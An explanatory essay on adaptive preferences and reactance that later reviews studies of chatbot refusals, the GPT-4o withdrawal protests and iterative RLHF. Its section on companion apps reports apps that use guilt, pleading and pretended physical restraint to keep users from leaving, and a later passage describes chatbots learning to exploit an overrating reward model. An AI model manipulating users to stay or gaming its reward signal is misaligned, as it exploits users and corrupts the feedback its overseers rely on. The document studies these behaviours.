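Some wants for scarce things, too, may disappear once people discover what caused them. In the cookie experiment, the 13 women who had worked out that scarcity was supposed to make cookies attractive rated the newly abundant ones highest. Perhaps recognizing the effect stopped it from working on them. They may also have been contradicting the researchers on purpose, which would itself be reactance.

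Sweet lemons, much like sour grapes, are not all equally non-autonomous. Someone who likes a poor show because the ticket was expensive needs another reason to like it once she realises why she does. But someone who came to like a dull town because her job kept her there long enough to make friends can know this and like the town just as much. The researchers who studied election forecasts and art posters didn't tell people why their ratings had changed and then ask them to rate again, so their results don't show how much of the change would have survived that knowledge.

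In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) denies that Colburn has found anything wrong with covertly formed preferences. He distinguishes the causes of a preference from the reasons that justify it. The flashed pictures may have caused the woman to want ice cream, but its taste justifies her in wanting it, and she can be right about that without knowing what caused the preference. Bruckner also distinguishes how a preference began from why a person keeps it.

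Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) gives an example of a preference with a bad origin. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. Now free of them, she still loves the game and would suffer a real loss if she had to stop. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn would accept a further condition about whether the person would repudiate the preference. Amy would not repudiate hers. With that condition added, the test depends largely on whether people approve of their own preferences.

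### Approving of one's own preferences

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to second-order desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Gerald Dworkin later defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or try to change them in light of such higher-order preferences. He added that hypnosis, manipulation or similar influences must not have subverted this reflection.

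Bruckner had used a similar idea in 2009 to defend adaptive preferences. As Breakey reports, he argued that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could have "autonomously retained" it. According to Breakey, many adaptive preferences would pass this test because most people want to be happy, and a hopeless desire brings disappointment, worry and wasted effort. They would therefore be glad to lose it, as the former footballer probably is.

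Breakey calls this kind of change Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, even when it is largely unconscious. He reserves "sour grapes" for people who go further and decide that the lost thing is not worth having for anyone. A woman who can't have a career may reasonably stop wanting one. If she concludes that careers are wrong for women, including her daughters, her preference is sour grapes. Breakey therefore thinks her preference should count when she consents to something that affects her, but should not decide which opportunities other women get.

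People who want to be happy have a reason to disapprove of a taste for forbidden fruit. Craving the grapes made the fox more miserable, and few people would approve of a want that did this to them. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, whom Breakey quotes, objected that anyone who can give or withhold what we want is our master. An authority has even more power over a person with a taste for forbidden fruit, because it can create a want in her just by announcing a ban. However, a runner who always wants a faster time may approve of being restless, and a campaigner may be glad that censorship made her care about a book she would otherwise have ignored.

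Sweet lemons are the hardest of these changes to call non-autonomous. They made the fox more satisfied without changing its opinion of the grapes, so only someone who considered contentment a fault would have reason to object.

Marilyn Friedman raised a serious objection to relying on endorsement. She imagines a woman raised to obey her husband who doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If higher-order preferences determine whether she is autonomous, she is autonomous when she suppresses her reluctance and washes up. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and tried to change her wish to obey. Colburn adds that this wish may itself be an adaptation to a society with few openings for independent women. In that case, her endorsement has the same defect as the preference it is supposed to validate.

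Endorsement can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Aelterman, Vansteenkiste and Haerens (2019), who studied why pupils follow or break classroom rules, note that some feel pressure to meet their own standards of non-compliance. A pupil like this may fully approve of his rule-breaking because he sees himself as someone who doesn't do as he is told. If strict teachers gave him that self-image, his approval is as much a reaction to them as his rule-breaking is.

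In his reply to Colburn, Bruckner says that he would now require people to reflect on how a preference formed as well as on its content. This might help in the boy's case, since he could be embarrassed to see how much his teachers had shaped him. It helps less with Friedman's wife, who may know exactly how her mother taught her to obey, and may be grateful for it. Her disapproval is no better a guide than her approval, because she disapproves of the one want that seems to be her own. Endorsement is a reasonable test for someone who lost one ambition in an otherwise free life. It is a much weaker test for people who grew up under the restriction, the group that most worried Elster's successors.

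### Whether unavailability is a reason

Another approach is to ask whether the restriction gives the person any reason to change her mind. Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes judgements about how options compare on particular criteria from the overall judgement about what to do. In one of his examples, a car buyer with a long commute cares more about fuel economy than about an elegant interior, so she prefers an economical car to an elegant one. Learning that she can't get the economical car gives her a good reason to buy the elegant one, but not to decide that fuel economy matters less than she thought, because her commute hasn't changed.

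Eftekhari argues that some adaptive preferences are irrational because the person has let an option's unavailability change judgements it has no bearing on. He allows unavailability to count in the overall judgement, though he doesn't say how much. Some people may keep pursuing something out of reach because giving it up would betray their values or their sense of who they are. So a woman barred from her country's universities makes no mistake if she stops applying, or if she keeps trying. She would be making a mistake if she decided that education was worthless because she was barred from it.

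Forbidden fruit in the strict sense involves the same mistake in reverse. A ban doesn't make a dull book better written, so it gives nobody a reason to think more highly of the prose. But a ban can give people new reasons to read a book, whereas the height of a vine gives nobody a new reason to eat the grapes. The ban may be evidence that the book contains something important, or it may make reading the book a form of protest. A reader who wants the book more for these reasons has made no mistake.

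Sweet lemons often have an advantage here, because having something tends to create reasons to value it. A person who has to live in a town makes friends and finds a favourite café there, and these are good reasons to want to stay. The buyer who ends up with the elegant car may correctly notice that the seats are comfortable. She goes wrong only if she decides that comfort always mattered more to her than fuel use.

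This test is about rationality, which some philosophers distinguish from autonomy. Costella, in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, doubts that a preference has to be autonomous to be rational. Rationality still matters to autonomy, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on autonomy assume that people should acquire their motives in a way that responds to their own reasoning. If a want changed for no reason the person would accept, its autonomy is therefore suspect.

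A more radical view is that adaptation is not what matters. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argued against Elster that people can fit their desires to what is possible and still be autonomous and rational. Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the standard examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Children who accept that they will never fly have adapted, and nobody thinks worse of their preferences for it. Similarly, if one fox decides the grapes are sour because it can't reach them, and a second because a crow lied to it, both are wrong, and the first seems no worse off than the second for having adapted.

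Eftekhari offers his account partly as an answer to Dorsey. It does identify a mistake that depends on unavailability, because the first fox treats the height of the vine as if it were a fact about the grapes. But preferences can change in either direction through this mistake. A reader who thinks better of a book's prose after it is banned makes it too. So Dorsey seems right that moving towards one's feasible set is not in itself a defect, and the same should apply to moving away from it.

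### Doing the opposite of what one is told

Forbidden fruit may be no more autonomous than sour grapes, although it looks more independent because the person hasn't given in. Suppose a father wants his son to become a lawyer. If the son is obedient, the father tells him to study law. If the son always does the opposite of what he is told, the father forbids him to study law. The father decides the outcome in both cases, as long as he knows which kind of son he has.

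Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, generalises this point. Ryan and Deci (2006), in *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy*, define the opposite of autonomy as regulation without self-endorsement. On this definition autonomy differs from independence, a distinction that Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) also draw in *Autonomy in adolescence*. A girl who takes her mother's advice because she finds it sensible is autonomous without being independent. Deci and Ryan wrote in 1985 that "both compliance and defiance have a quality of being pressured and conflicted".

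Koestner and Losier (1996), in *Distinguishing Reactive versus Reflective Autonomy*, tested whether people who resist influence also tend to choose for themselves. They measured what they call reactive autonomy by asking people which adjectives described them, including "independent", "rebellious" and "headstrong". They measured reflective autonomy with short scenarios. In one, a colleague gets a promotion the participant might have had. People score as reflectively autonomous if they would probably look at their own performance, and as control-oriented if they would probably think the colleague had played office politics. Control-oriented people take their cues from rewards, pressures and a sense of what they must do.

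Among 141 people, reactive autonomy correlated only 0.14 with reflective autonomy, which could easily be chance, and 0.31 with control orientation. Among another 115 people, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.34. So people who describe themselves as rebellious are, if anything, slightly more attentive to outside pressures than others. In a second study, 51 women recorded their moods twice a day for two weeks. Those high in reactive autonomy more often named an unpleasant event as the one that had affected them most, and those high in reflective autonomy did so less often.

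These results show that rebelliousness is a poor sign of autonomy, but not that defiance is always controlled. A correlation of 0.31 is compatible with many rebels paying little attention to pressure. The list of adjectives also includes "arrogant", "hostile" and "tactless", and scores on it depended heavily on how disagreeable people were. Someone who politely refuses to obey an unjust rule might get a low score.

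*Rebels With a Cause?* (Van Petegem, Soenens and colleagues, 2015) reports four more direct studies of defiance, involving 1,472 young people aged 12 to 21. In the first, 544 Flemish pupils described their parents. Those whose parents used guilt, threats or conditional affection felt more pressured at home, and those who felt more pressured were more inclined to resist their parents' rules. How clearly the parents set out rules and expectations made no detectable difference. This suggests that adolescents resist pressure more than rules as such, whereas Brehm's theory seems to imply that any restriction arouses reactance.

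In the fourth study, 289 adolescents imagined coming home with bad grades and hearing their mother ask them to study more. Van Petegem and colleagues randomly varied how she asked. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 5:

| The mother's style | Feeling pressured | Wish to defy her | Intention to study more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Neutral | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Supportive of the child's autonomy | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

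The controlling request made adolescents feel much more pressured and somewhat more defiant, but even then most had little wish to rebel. The differences in how much they intended to study were too small to distinguish from chance. Those who felt more defiant intended to study less, though this is only a correlation.

The studies support the claim that defiant adolescents tend to feel pressured, but they don't establish that the defiance is not the adolescents' own. Van Petegem and colleagues take that second claim from the theory, reasoning that the rules a person opposes determine what she does. Political prisoners who refuse to sign a confession also feel intense pressure, and the demand determines what they refuse, but their refusal may still be a carefully considered decision of their own.

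The best defence of forbidden fruit starts from cases where the want depends on a ban but also expresses a value that the person already held and would endorse. For example, a person may have decided after reflection that nobody should control what she reads. When the government bans a newspaper, she has a new reason to read it. Self-determination theory can accept this defence because it treats an action as autonomous when the person has weighed an influence and assented to it, and people can weigh a demand and refuse it.

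Considered defiance should be more selective than automatic defiance. Someone who objects to domination will usually accept a speed limit or a doctor's advice, but will object to a ban on a newspaper she despises. Van Petegem, Vansteenkiste and Soenens (2014) describe oppositional defiance as reactive because its main goal is to oppose what the parents want, which leaves little room for negotiation. A girl who would accept a later curfew is trying to get something for herself, while one who would reject any curfew her parents proposed, even the one she had asked for, is still letting their wishes determine her choices.

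The defence works better for actions than for cravings. People defy the government by reading a banned newspaper, but not merely by longing for it. Similarly, the students in the record experiment did not assert any freedom by rating the missing record more highly. Schumpe and Leander may be right that reactance serves a need for autonomy, but the case of the lawyer's son shows that a desire can arise from that need and still leave someone else in control.

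The contrast between pressure and assent also applies to the other two changes. A pupil who gives up a hobby to avoid his father's contempt is complying under pressure, and so is one who talks himself into liking the career his father chose. A pupil who accepts a school rule because he has come to see its point is assenting to it. A high vine exerts no social pressure, however, so this test is of little use for judging Aesop's fox.

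### Making the best of what one has

Sweet lemons can be reasonable, although they are usually criticised as a form of self-deception. Suppose someone doesn't get into her first-choice university and discovers within weeks that the second choice suits her better. How much she enjoys the next three years will depend partly on the university, which is now settled, and partly on her attitude to it, which she can still change. She would be foolish not to read about its best courses and find out what the town is like if this makes her happier.

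Suppose it costs her 1 unit of effort to learn to appreciate a place, and doing so adds 3 units of enjoyment if she ends up there. If p is the probability that she goes, the effort is worthwhile when

3p > 1,

so when her chance of going is above one third. At 20 per cent she would expect to gain 0.6 for an effort of 1, and at 80 per cent she would expect to gain 2.4. This is roughly how people in the experiments behaved. Students objected less to a large rise in fees when it was more likely, and those who couldn't exchange their photographs came to like them more than those who could. The fit doesn't prove that they were calculating, and Elster would add that the benefits of a change of taste don't explain how it happened. It does show that a sensible person might choose to change in much the same way.

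One objection is that changing tastes can cost money. Suppose the fox's berries are worth 4 to it today, and it agrees to sell them in a month for 5. By then it has grown fond of them and values them at 7, so it will pay up to 2 to get out of the sale. It can end up with the same berries and 2 less. It would avoid the loss if it foresaw that it would grow fond of them, but people apparently tend not to foresee such changes. Few people are offered such contracts, though, and almost everyone has to live with second choices.

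A more serious objection is that someone who attends only to a university's good points will form a false picture of it, even if she invents none of them. This does little harm when nothing remains to be decided, but it does more if she could still transfer, or if students could get the university to mend its leaking roof. Attending to the good points is therefore easiest to defend when the outcome really is fixed, and most dangerous when people treat something as fixed that they could change together.

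Oppression is the obvious example, though many of the standard cases are not sweet lemons. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman in an abusive marriage, who thought that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Breakey points out that Vasanti hated the abuse and was resigned to it, so she had changed what she thought she could expect but not what she wanted. Elster's prisoner who comes to want to be a camp guard is a real and terrible case of upgrading. Nothing good about a guard's life could justify his new ranking.

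### The verdicts

Sweet lemons have the best claim to be autonomous, if the person sees real merits in what she has. A craving for forbidden fruit has the weakest claim. The person may understand her craving better than the fox understands its contempt for the grapes, but she usually has no good reason for it and wouldn't choose to have it. Considered defiance is an exception and can be as autonomous as any other want. Sour grapes vary most, because the term covers both the fox's false belief and the footballer's sensible change of heart.

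| Test | Sour grapes | Forbidden fruit | Sweet lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the preference survive if the person knew its cause? | No, if it rests on a false belief; often yes, if she has lost interest | Often yes | No, if she has talked herself into it; yes, if she has found real merits |
| Would she endorse it on reflection? | Often, if the desire was hopeless | Rarely, unless she values the restlessness or the defiance | Usually |
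| Does the restriction give her a reason for the change? | A reason to stop trying, but not to think less of the option | Only if the ban is informative or worth resisting | Often, because having something creates reasons to value it |
| Is she free of control by whoever imposed the restriction? | Not if she gave up under pressure | Not if she defies automatically; yes, if she objects to being dominated | Not if she feels she has to approve; yes, if she sees the point |

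## Studies of AI systems that refuse requests or are withdrawn

The question of whether a craving for forbidden things is a person's own is relevant to AI systems only if those systems cause such cravings. Chatbots often decline requests, and companies sometimes replace or hold back a system that people want to use. Researchers have begun to study how people respond, but most have not measured how much people want what they can't get.

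People can be annoyed when a chatbot refuses a request, or miss one that has been withdrawn, without having a counteradaptive preference. They have one only if they value the help or the chatbot more because it is out of reach. A man may be annoyed that a chatbot won't help him write a speech, but want its help no more than he did before it refused. A woman who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year may miss it badly when the company retires it because she is attached to it, but she was just as attached the day before.

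### Advice against a favourite

*Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) comes closest to measuring such a change. Written when online shops were beginning to use software that recommends products, it examines what happens when advice contradicts what a shopper already prefers. The participants filled in paper booklets and the advice came from magazines, so the study is a forerunner of research on AI rather than part of it.

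In the first experiment, 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania compared the taste scores and calories of four granola bars, two of which were clearly better than the others. They then read a recommendation and chose a bar. When a health magazine recommended one of the good bars, 71 per cent of students chose it, compared with 93 per cent when the magazine recommended against it. Advice from an ordinary shopper who had taken part in a taste test made no reliable difference. However, each group had only about 16 students, and no group chose without advice.

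The second experiment used the same idea as the record experiment. All 90 students read the magazine's advice about the good bar. Some expected that any sample they received would be the bar they had picked, and others expected a random one. These are the shares who picked the good bar:

| The magazine's advice | Expected the bar they picked | Expected a random bar |
|---|---|---|
| For the good bar | 65% | 75% |
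| Against the good bar | 95% | 44% |

Students who stood to get what they picked went against the magazine's advice, while the others tended to follow it. Both groups had read the same advice, so what it implied about the bar can't by itself explain the difference. The first group may have thought harder because their choice had consequences. Fitzsimons and Lehmann reply that careful students would merely have ignored the magazine, but these students chose the bar more often after a warning than after a recommendation.

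A third experiment, with 119 students, added a questionnaire about how strongly they dislike being told what to do. After the warning, 79 per cent of those who disliked it more chose the good bar, compared with 36 per cent of the rest. After the recommendation, the figures were 53 and 63 per cent. These percentages imply that 33 of the 57 students who read the warning chose the bar, as did 36 of the 62 who read the recommendation. Both come to 58 per cent, so the advice appears to have had no effect if you look only at the totals. Elster had warned that opposite reactions can cancel out like this. They did not cancel out in a fourth experiment, about cars, where a warning made the students who more strongly disliked being told what to do much keener to choose the car and had no effect on the others.

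These experiments measured choice, which is better evidence of wanting than annoyance is. But nobody withheld the granola bar, and picking it was also a way to defy the magazine, so the students may have liked it no more than before. They did not much enjoy defying the magazine either. In the first experiment, students who had read a warning against the good bar rated their satisfaction with their decision at 4.7 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for those who had read a recommendation for it.

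In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 Americans to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as eat a large fast-food meal despite high blood pressure. Each person told a chatbot about two such plans, and the chatbot discouraged both in the same style. It gave a blunt instruction, made a polite suggestion, or seemed to let slip a harsher opinion before correcting itself.

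| Style of advice | Anger (1 to 7) | Feeling of threatened freedom (1 to 7) | Plan unaffected | Would change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2.45 | 2.75 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 27% | 33% |
| Apparent slip | 2.39 | 2.83 | 40% | 22% |

Blunt advice annoyed people more than polite advice did and persuaded fewer of them, but few people got really angry, even with the blunt chatbot. For the last two columns, a researcher coded what people wrote about their intentions. The test of whether the styles differed treats each person's two answers as if they came from two people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

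The study measured how annoyed people were and what they intended to do, but not how much they wanted the burger. A few participants did describe something like forbidden fruit. One wrote that the blunt chatbot made them "want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". The study put such answers in the same category as those of people who were unmoved, so it doesn't show how common spite was. It was also limited by its use of imaginary plans, because someone who is only pretending to want a burger has no real desire for the advice to strengthen.

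### Refusals to answer and refusals to help

A person can ignore unwelcome advice, but if a chatbot refuses to answer her question, she has to do without its answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions on subjects such as health and law, each followed by a reply the researchers had prepared. Some replies were correct and some were deliberately wrong. One version of the system never refused. The other four refused to answer either two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason. The reason was always that the system had found too little information or conflicting information.

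At the end, participants rated the system's competence, trustworthiness, friendliness and other qualities on a five-point scale. Their overall ratings did not differ detectably between the five versions, but with about 120 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points.

The exception was people with a high need for cognitive closure, who strongly want definite answers and dislike uncertainty. Nahar and colleagues measured this need by asking people how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described them. Those who scored one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that refused.

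People judged individual refusals much more harshly. Their satisfaction with an unexplained refusal was about 1.2 out of 5, whether the system refused twice or four times. When the system gave a reason, satisfaction rose to 1.9 with two refusals but only to 1.4 with four, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. They didn't think the system's answers were any more accurate when it sometimes refused. Participants with a high need for closure were no less satisfied with refusals relative to answers than other participants were, but they were slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

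Nahar and colleagues therefore measured people's opinions of the system and their dissatisfaction with refusals, but not how much they valued the missing answers. People had little reason to care about those answers, since the researchers had chosen the questions. Saying that a system is "unable to answer" also suggests that it can't answer rather than that it won't, which gives people little reason to feel that anyone has restricted their freedom. Refusals on ethical grounds may be different, and Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users rated those much lower.

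The same method could test for forbidden fruit with one more rating. Participants saw each question before they clicked to reveal the reply. Researchers could ask participants before the click how much they want to know the answer, and ask again after a refusal. If the rating rose more after a refusal than after an ordinary delay, the refusal would have made participants want the answer more.

The participants in *Beyond Compliance*, an interview study by Qin and colleagues (2026), cared more about what they were asking for. The 22 participants, all creative writers, brought their own unfinished work and three requests they would normally make of a chatbot, for help with planning, drafting and revising. The chatbot first answered all three. The researchers then made it refuse the same requests at least 18 times in total, in tones that ranged from romantic to scornful. Each time, it said that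 a writer shouldn't ask AI for this, that AI lacked the necessary abilities, and that three other activities would be more useful.

Some writers found the refusals helpful. One, who had planned to tidy up the chatbot's output, decided after a refusal to look for more source material first. Another, who had wanted new ideas, decided to think harder about their existing ones. Writers who knew exactly what they wanted were more likely to find a refusal merely disruptive, and one said that refusals at the start of a project might make people give up. A few took the scornful refusals as a challenge, while others thought them too personal.

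These refusals came with arguments, so a writer who decides that her own ideas are better than anything a chatbot could offer may simply have found the arguments convincing, though her reaction might look like sour grapes and sweet lemons together. One participant, who was writing about a real religion, took a refusal as a sign that the chatbot might have led the story astray. This was a change of belief based on poor evidence, because the same chatbot had answered the same request earlier in the session.

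The study recorded what writers thought of the refusals, including their annoyance. It did not measure how much they wanted the chatbot's help before and after the refusals. The help was also not really missing, because the writers had already seen the answers.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner to talk to, and some of them restrict what users can do by discouraging them from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. Across five of them, 37 per cent of the replies pressured the user to stay, for instance by using guilt, hinting at something interesting to come, or pretending to physically restrain them. The share ranged from 14 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, which is meant to support mental health, never did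 this. Another AI system wrote the user's side of these conversations, so they don't show how people respond.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average number of further messages |
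|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| It complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| It objects that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| It pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

People stayed longer when the chatbot told them they couldn't go, even though reactance should make them want to leave. Their replies explain why. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who suggested talking again after eight in the evening, while others were telling the chatbot off.

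People who felt angrier after the chatbot's reply sent more messages but did not stay longer, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people carried on. People rated these feelings afterwards, so the evidence that anger caused the extra messages is only moderate. The experiment also gives good reason not to measure desire by time or messages, since by that standard people preferred a chatbot that grabbed their arm to one that wished them a peaceful day.

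The reply that kept people longest withheld one more thing the chatbot had to say. Everyone who wrote back to it showed curiosity, and curiosity also helped to explain why people stayed. This is not enough to show a forbidden fruit effect, because people might have been just as eager to hear the message if the chatbot had offered to tell them the next day.

The experiment measured annoyance and curiosity, not how much people wanted to leave. In a further experiment that came closer to measuring this, these tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, and coercive or needy replies had some of the worst effects. But people may only have thought less of the app, which would belong in the "grass is greener" cell of the grid.

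### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model (the system that produces replies) in ChatGPT and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. Many people had come to prefer GPT-4o's replies. They protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, collected the 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and sorted the posts into ten overlapping categories. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it as a tool, for example in a creative business. Some users had named their chatbot and mourned it as a friend.

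Lai also searched the posts for words about lost choice. Explicit complaints appeared in 72 posts (5 per cent), and 31 of these used words of coercion, such as "forced" or "imposed". This is probably an undercount, because a word list misses people who make the same complaint in other terms. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

| What the post said about choice | Number of posts | Also appealed to users' rights | Also expressed grief or betrayal |
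|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 31 | 52% | 13% |
| Explicit loss of choice | 41 | 15% | 17% |
| Neither | 1,410 | 15% | 14% |

Lai suggests that being denied a choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights, which would fit reactance theory. The evidence is thin. Only the posts about coercion stand out, and the 52 per cent figure represents just 16 of 31 posts. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so a few angry people could have written most of those 16. Complaining that a company forced something on you is also close in meaning to complaining about your rights.

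The last column of the table is more relevant to forbidden fruit. If losing the choice had made people long for GPT-4o, posts that complained about choice should have expressed grief more often than the others, but the two groups did so about equally often. With 72 posts the comparison is rough, and it can't exclude a rate of grief nearly twice as high, or a third lower, in the posts that complained about choice. But it provides no evidence that resenting the restriction made people fonder of the model.

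The study therefore measured the attachment and annoyance that people expressed in public. It did not measure whether they valued GPT-4o more once it was gone, because nobody had asked them beforehand how much they valued it. Like the Chinese users of Instagram, they had lost something they used every day, so habit and affection could explain why they wanted it back. The hashtag also selected for people who wanted to keep the model, because those who never noticed the change or came to prefer GPT-5 had no reason to post under it.

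Whether the protesters had really lost something is a separate question. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o, the protests resumed, and many people complained that the newer models had no empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this complaint. They ran 14 scripted conversations, about matters such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times each with GPT-4o and two newer models. An AI system then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. These are the averages for the three qualities that matter most here:

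| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The three models did not differ reliably in empathy. The newer ones were better at recognising that someone was in danger and somewhat more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. Some serious failures do not show in the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

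If GPT-4o was no more empathetic than its successors, the protesters may have come to idealise it after losing it, which would be a forbidden fruit effect or something close to it. But the study only weakly supports that conclusion. No people took part, and the scoring system belongs to a company that one of the researchers founded. Nearly all the empathy scores were close to 9, so the scale may have been too coarse to show a difference that users could feel. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller relative of the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025.

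Empathy was only part of what people said they missed. In the posts Lai collected, users also praised GPT-4o's creativity and personality, and some had months of shared history with it. Losing a particular companion can hurt even if the replacement is as good in every way a test can measure.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o fondly because its replies were more variable, and so occasionally brilliant. They did not study users' memories, so this is a guess. Their figures also give it little support, since o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and few people mourned that model. They answer that ordinary users rarely talked to o4-mini. If so, familiarity alone explains much of the difference.

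The protesters' complaints about GPT-5 may be as important as their praise for GPT-4o. They described the new model as less creative, less reliable and unpleasant to deal with. The women in Miami who had to change detergents also thought less of the new product, without thinking more of the old one. To find out whether the same happened with GPT-4o, researchers would need people to rate both models before and after the change, preferably without knowing which model wrote each reply.

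### A model that few people could use

Most people who heard about Claude Mythos Preview had never used it, whereas GPT-4o's users lost a model they knew well. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use it to make their software more secure. Anthropic explained that the model was far better at hacking than earlier ones.

This explanation makes the case hard to interpret as forbidden fruit, because a company that holds back a product for being too powerful also tells everyone that it is powerful. A programmer could want Mythos more for its implied power, not because it was restricted, just as a reader could want a banned book after inferring that it must contain something interesting.

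Restricted access also makes such a reputation hard to check, because people who can't try a model can't discover its limits. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so most people still could not try everything this class of model could do.

Because the limited release was not a study, it did not measure how much people wanted Mythos, how annoyed they were to be left out, or whether they felt attached to it. Sign-ups for the later model could not measure this either, since a company may want a powerful tool simply because it is useful. A survey could give security staff the same test results for an unnamed model, tell half of them that only selected organisations may use it, and ask all of them what they would pay. If those told of the restriction offered more, the test results could not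 explain the difference, though some of them might still suspect that the model was more capable than the results showed.

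## What this implies for AI systems that control access to options

A company deciding whether to keep limiting access to an AI system will often look at how much people want what they can't have. It can count requests, complaints or waiting-list sign-ups, or train the system on users' ratings. But if the limit has changed what people want, these data partly reflect the limit's effect.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a company's chatbot could make long videos at a cost of 6 per user. A typical user values the videos at 5 when anyone can make them, 7 while the company withholds them but says it might change its mind, and 3 once the company has ruled them out for good.

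| How the company treats the videos | Worth to the user | Cost | What the figures recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely available | 5 | 6 | Withdraw them |
| Withheld for now | 7 | 6 | Grant them |
| Ruled out for good | 3 | 6 | Go on refusing |

A system that grants requests whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks will make videos for users who first received a tentative refusal and turn away users who received a firm one. Each decision looks right given what the user wants by then, but both groups started with the same tastes and differed only in how firmly they were refused.

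Tentative refusals lead the system in a circle. Once it grants the videos, they are worth only 5, which is a reason to withdraw them. If it withdraws them tentatively, they are worth 7 again. It would record a gain of 1 for each grant and a saving of 1 for each withdrawal, while everyone ended up where they began. Each step would look like an improvement, as it did to the man who traded away his meat and fish.

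A firm refusal is more dangerous because nothing exposes the mistake. Suppose the videos cost only 4. Users with free access value them at 5, so the company should provide them, but users who have been firmly refused value them at 3, so refusing looks right too. A company that began with a firm refusal could survey its users every year and never find out that it was wrong.

Real effects are probably smaller than this, and the best evidence for them, the study of phone bans, did not involve AI. But requests can be a misleading guide to what people want even if nobody's wants change, because people who expect a refusal stop asking.

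### Systems that affect their own evidence

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Some performative predictions are self-fulfilling, such as the judgement that users don't much want the videos, which becomes true once it leads to a firm refusal. Others are self-negating, such as the judgement that the videos are worth 7, which stops being true when the company acts on it.

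Philosophers saw part of this difficulty earlier. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, warned against building AI that simply follows the preferences people reveal in their behaviour, partly because those preferences are adaptive. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that designers of recommender systems, which pick videos or products for people, have no coherent account of how preferences relate to choices and welfare, even though they usually justify these systems as satisfying preferences.

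The closest technical parallel is how companies train chatbots. People compare answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Companies often repeat the process, retraining the reward model on the chatbot's latest answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that if the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the chatbot produces more of it, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error.

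Gauthier and his co-authors trace the failure to a missing term in the mathematics. The usual method adjusts the chatbot as if the reward model would stay the same, so it ignores how the chatbot's answers will change later scores. They put the term back as a penalty on the chatbot's influence over the reward model, which prevented the failure in simulations and in a small language model.

Their analysis assumes that people's real preferences stay fixed and only the reward model is wrong. In the video example the preferences change, so even accurate data from users who have heard a firm no will give a figure of 3.

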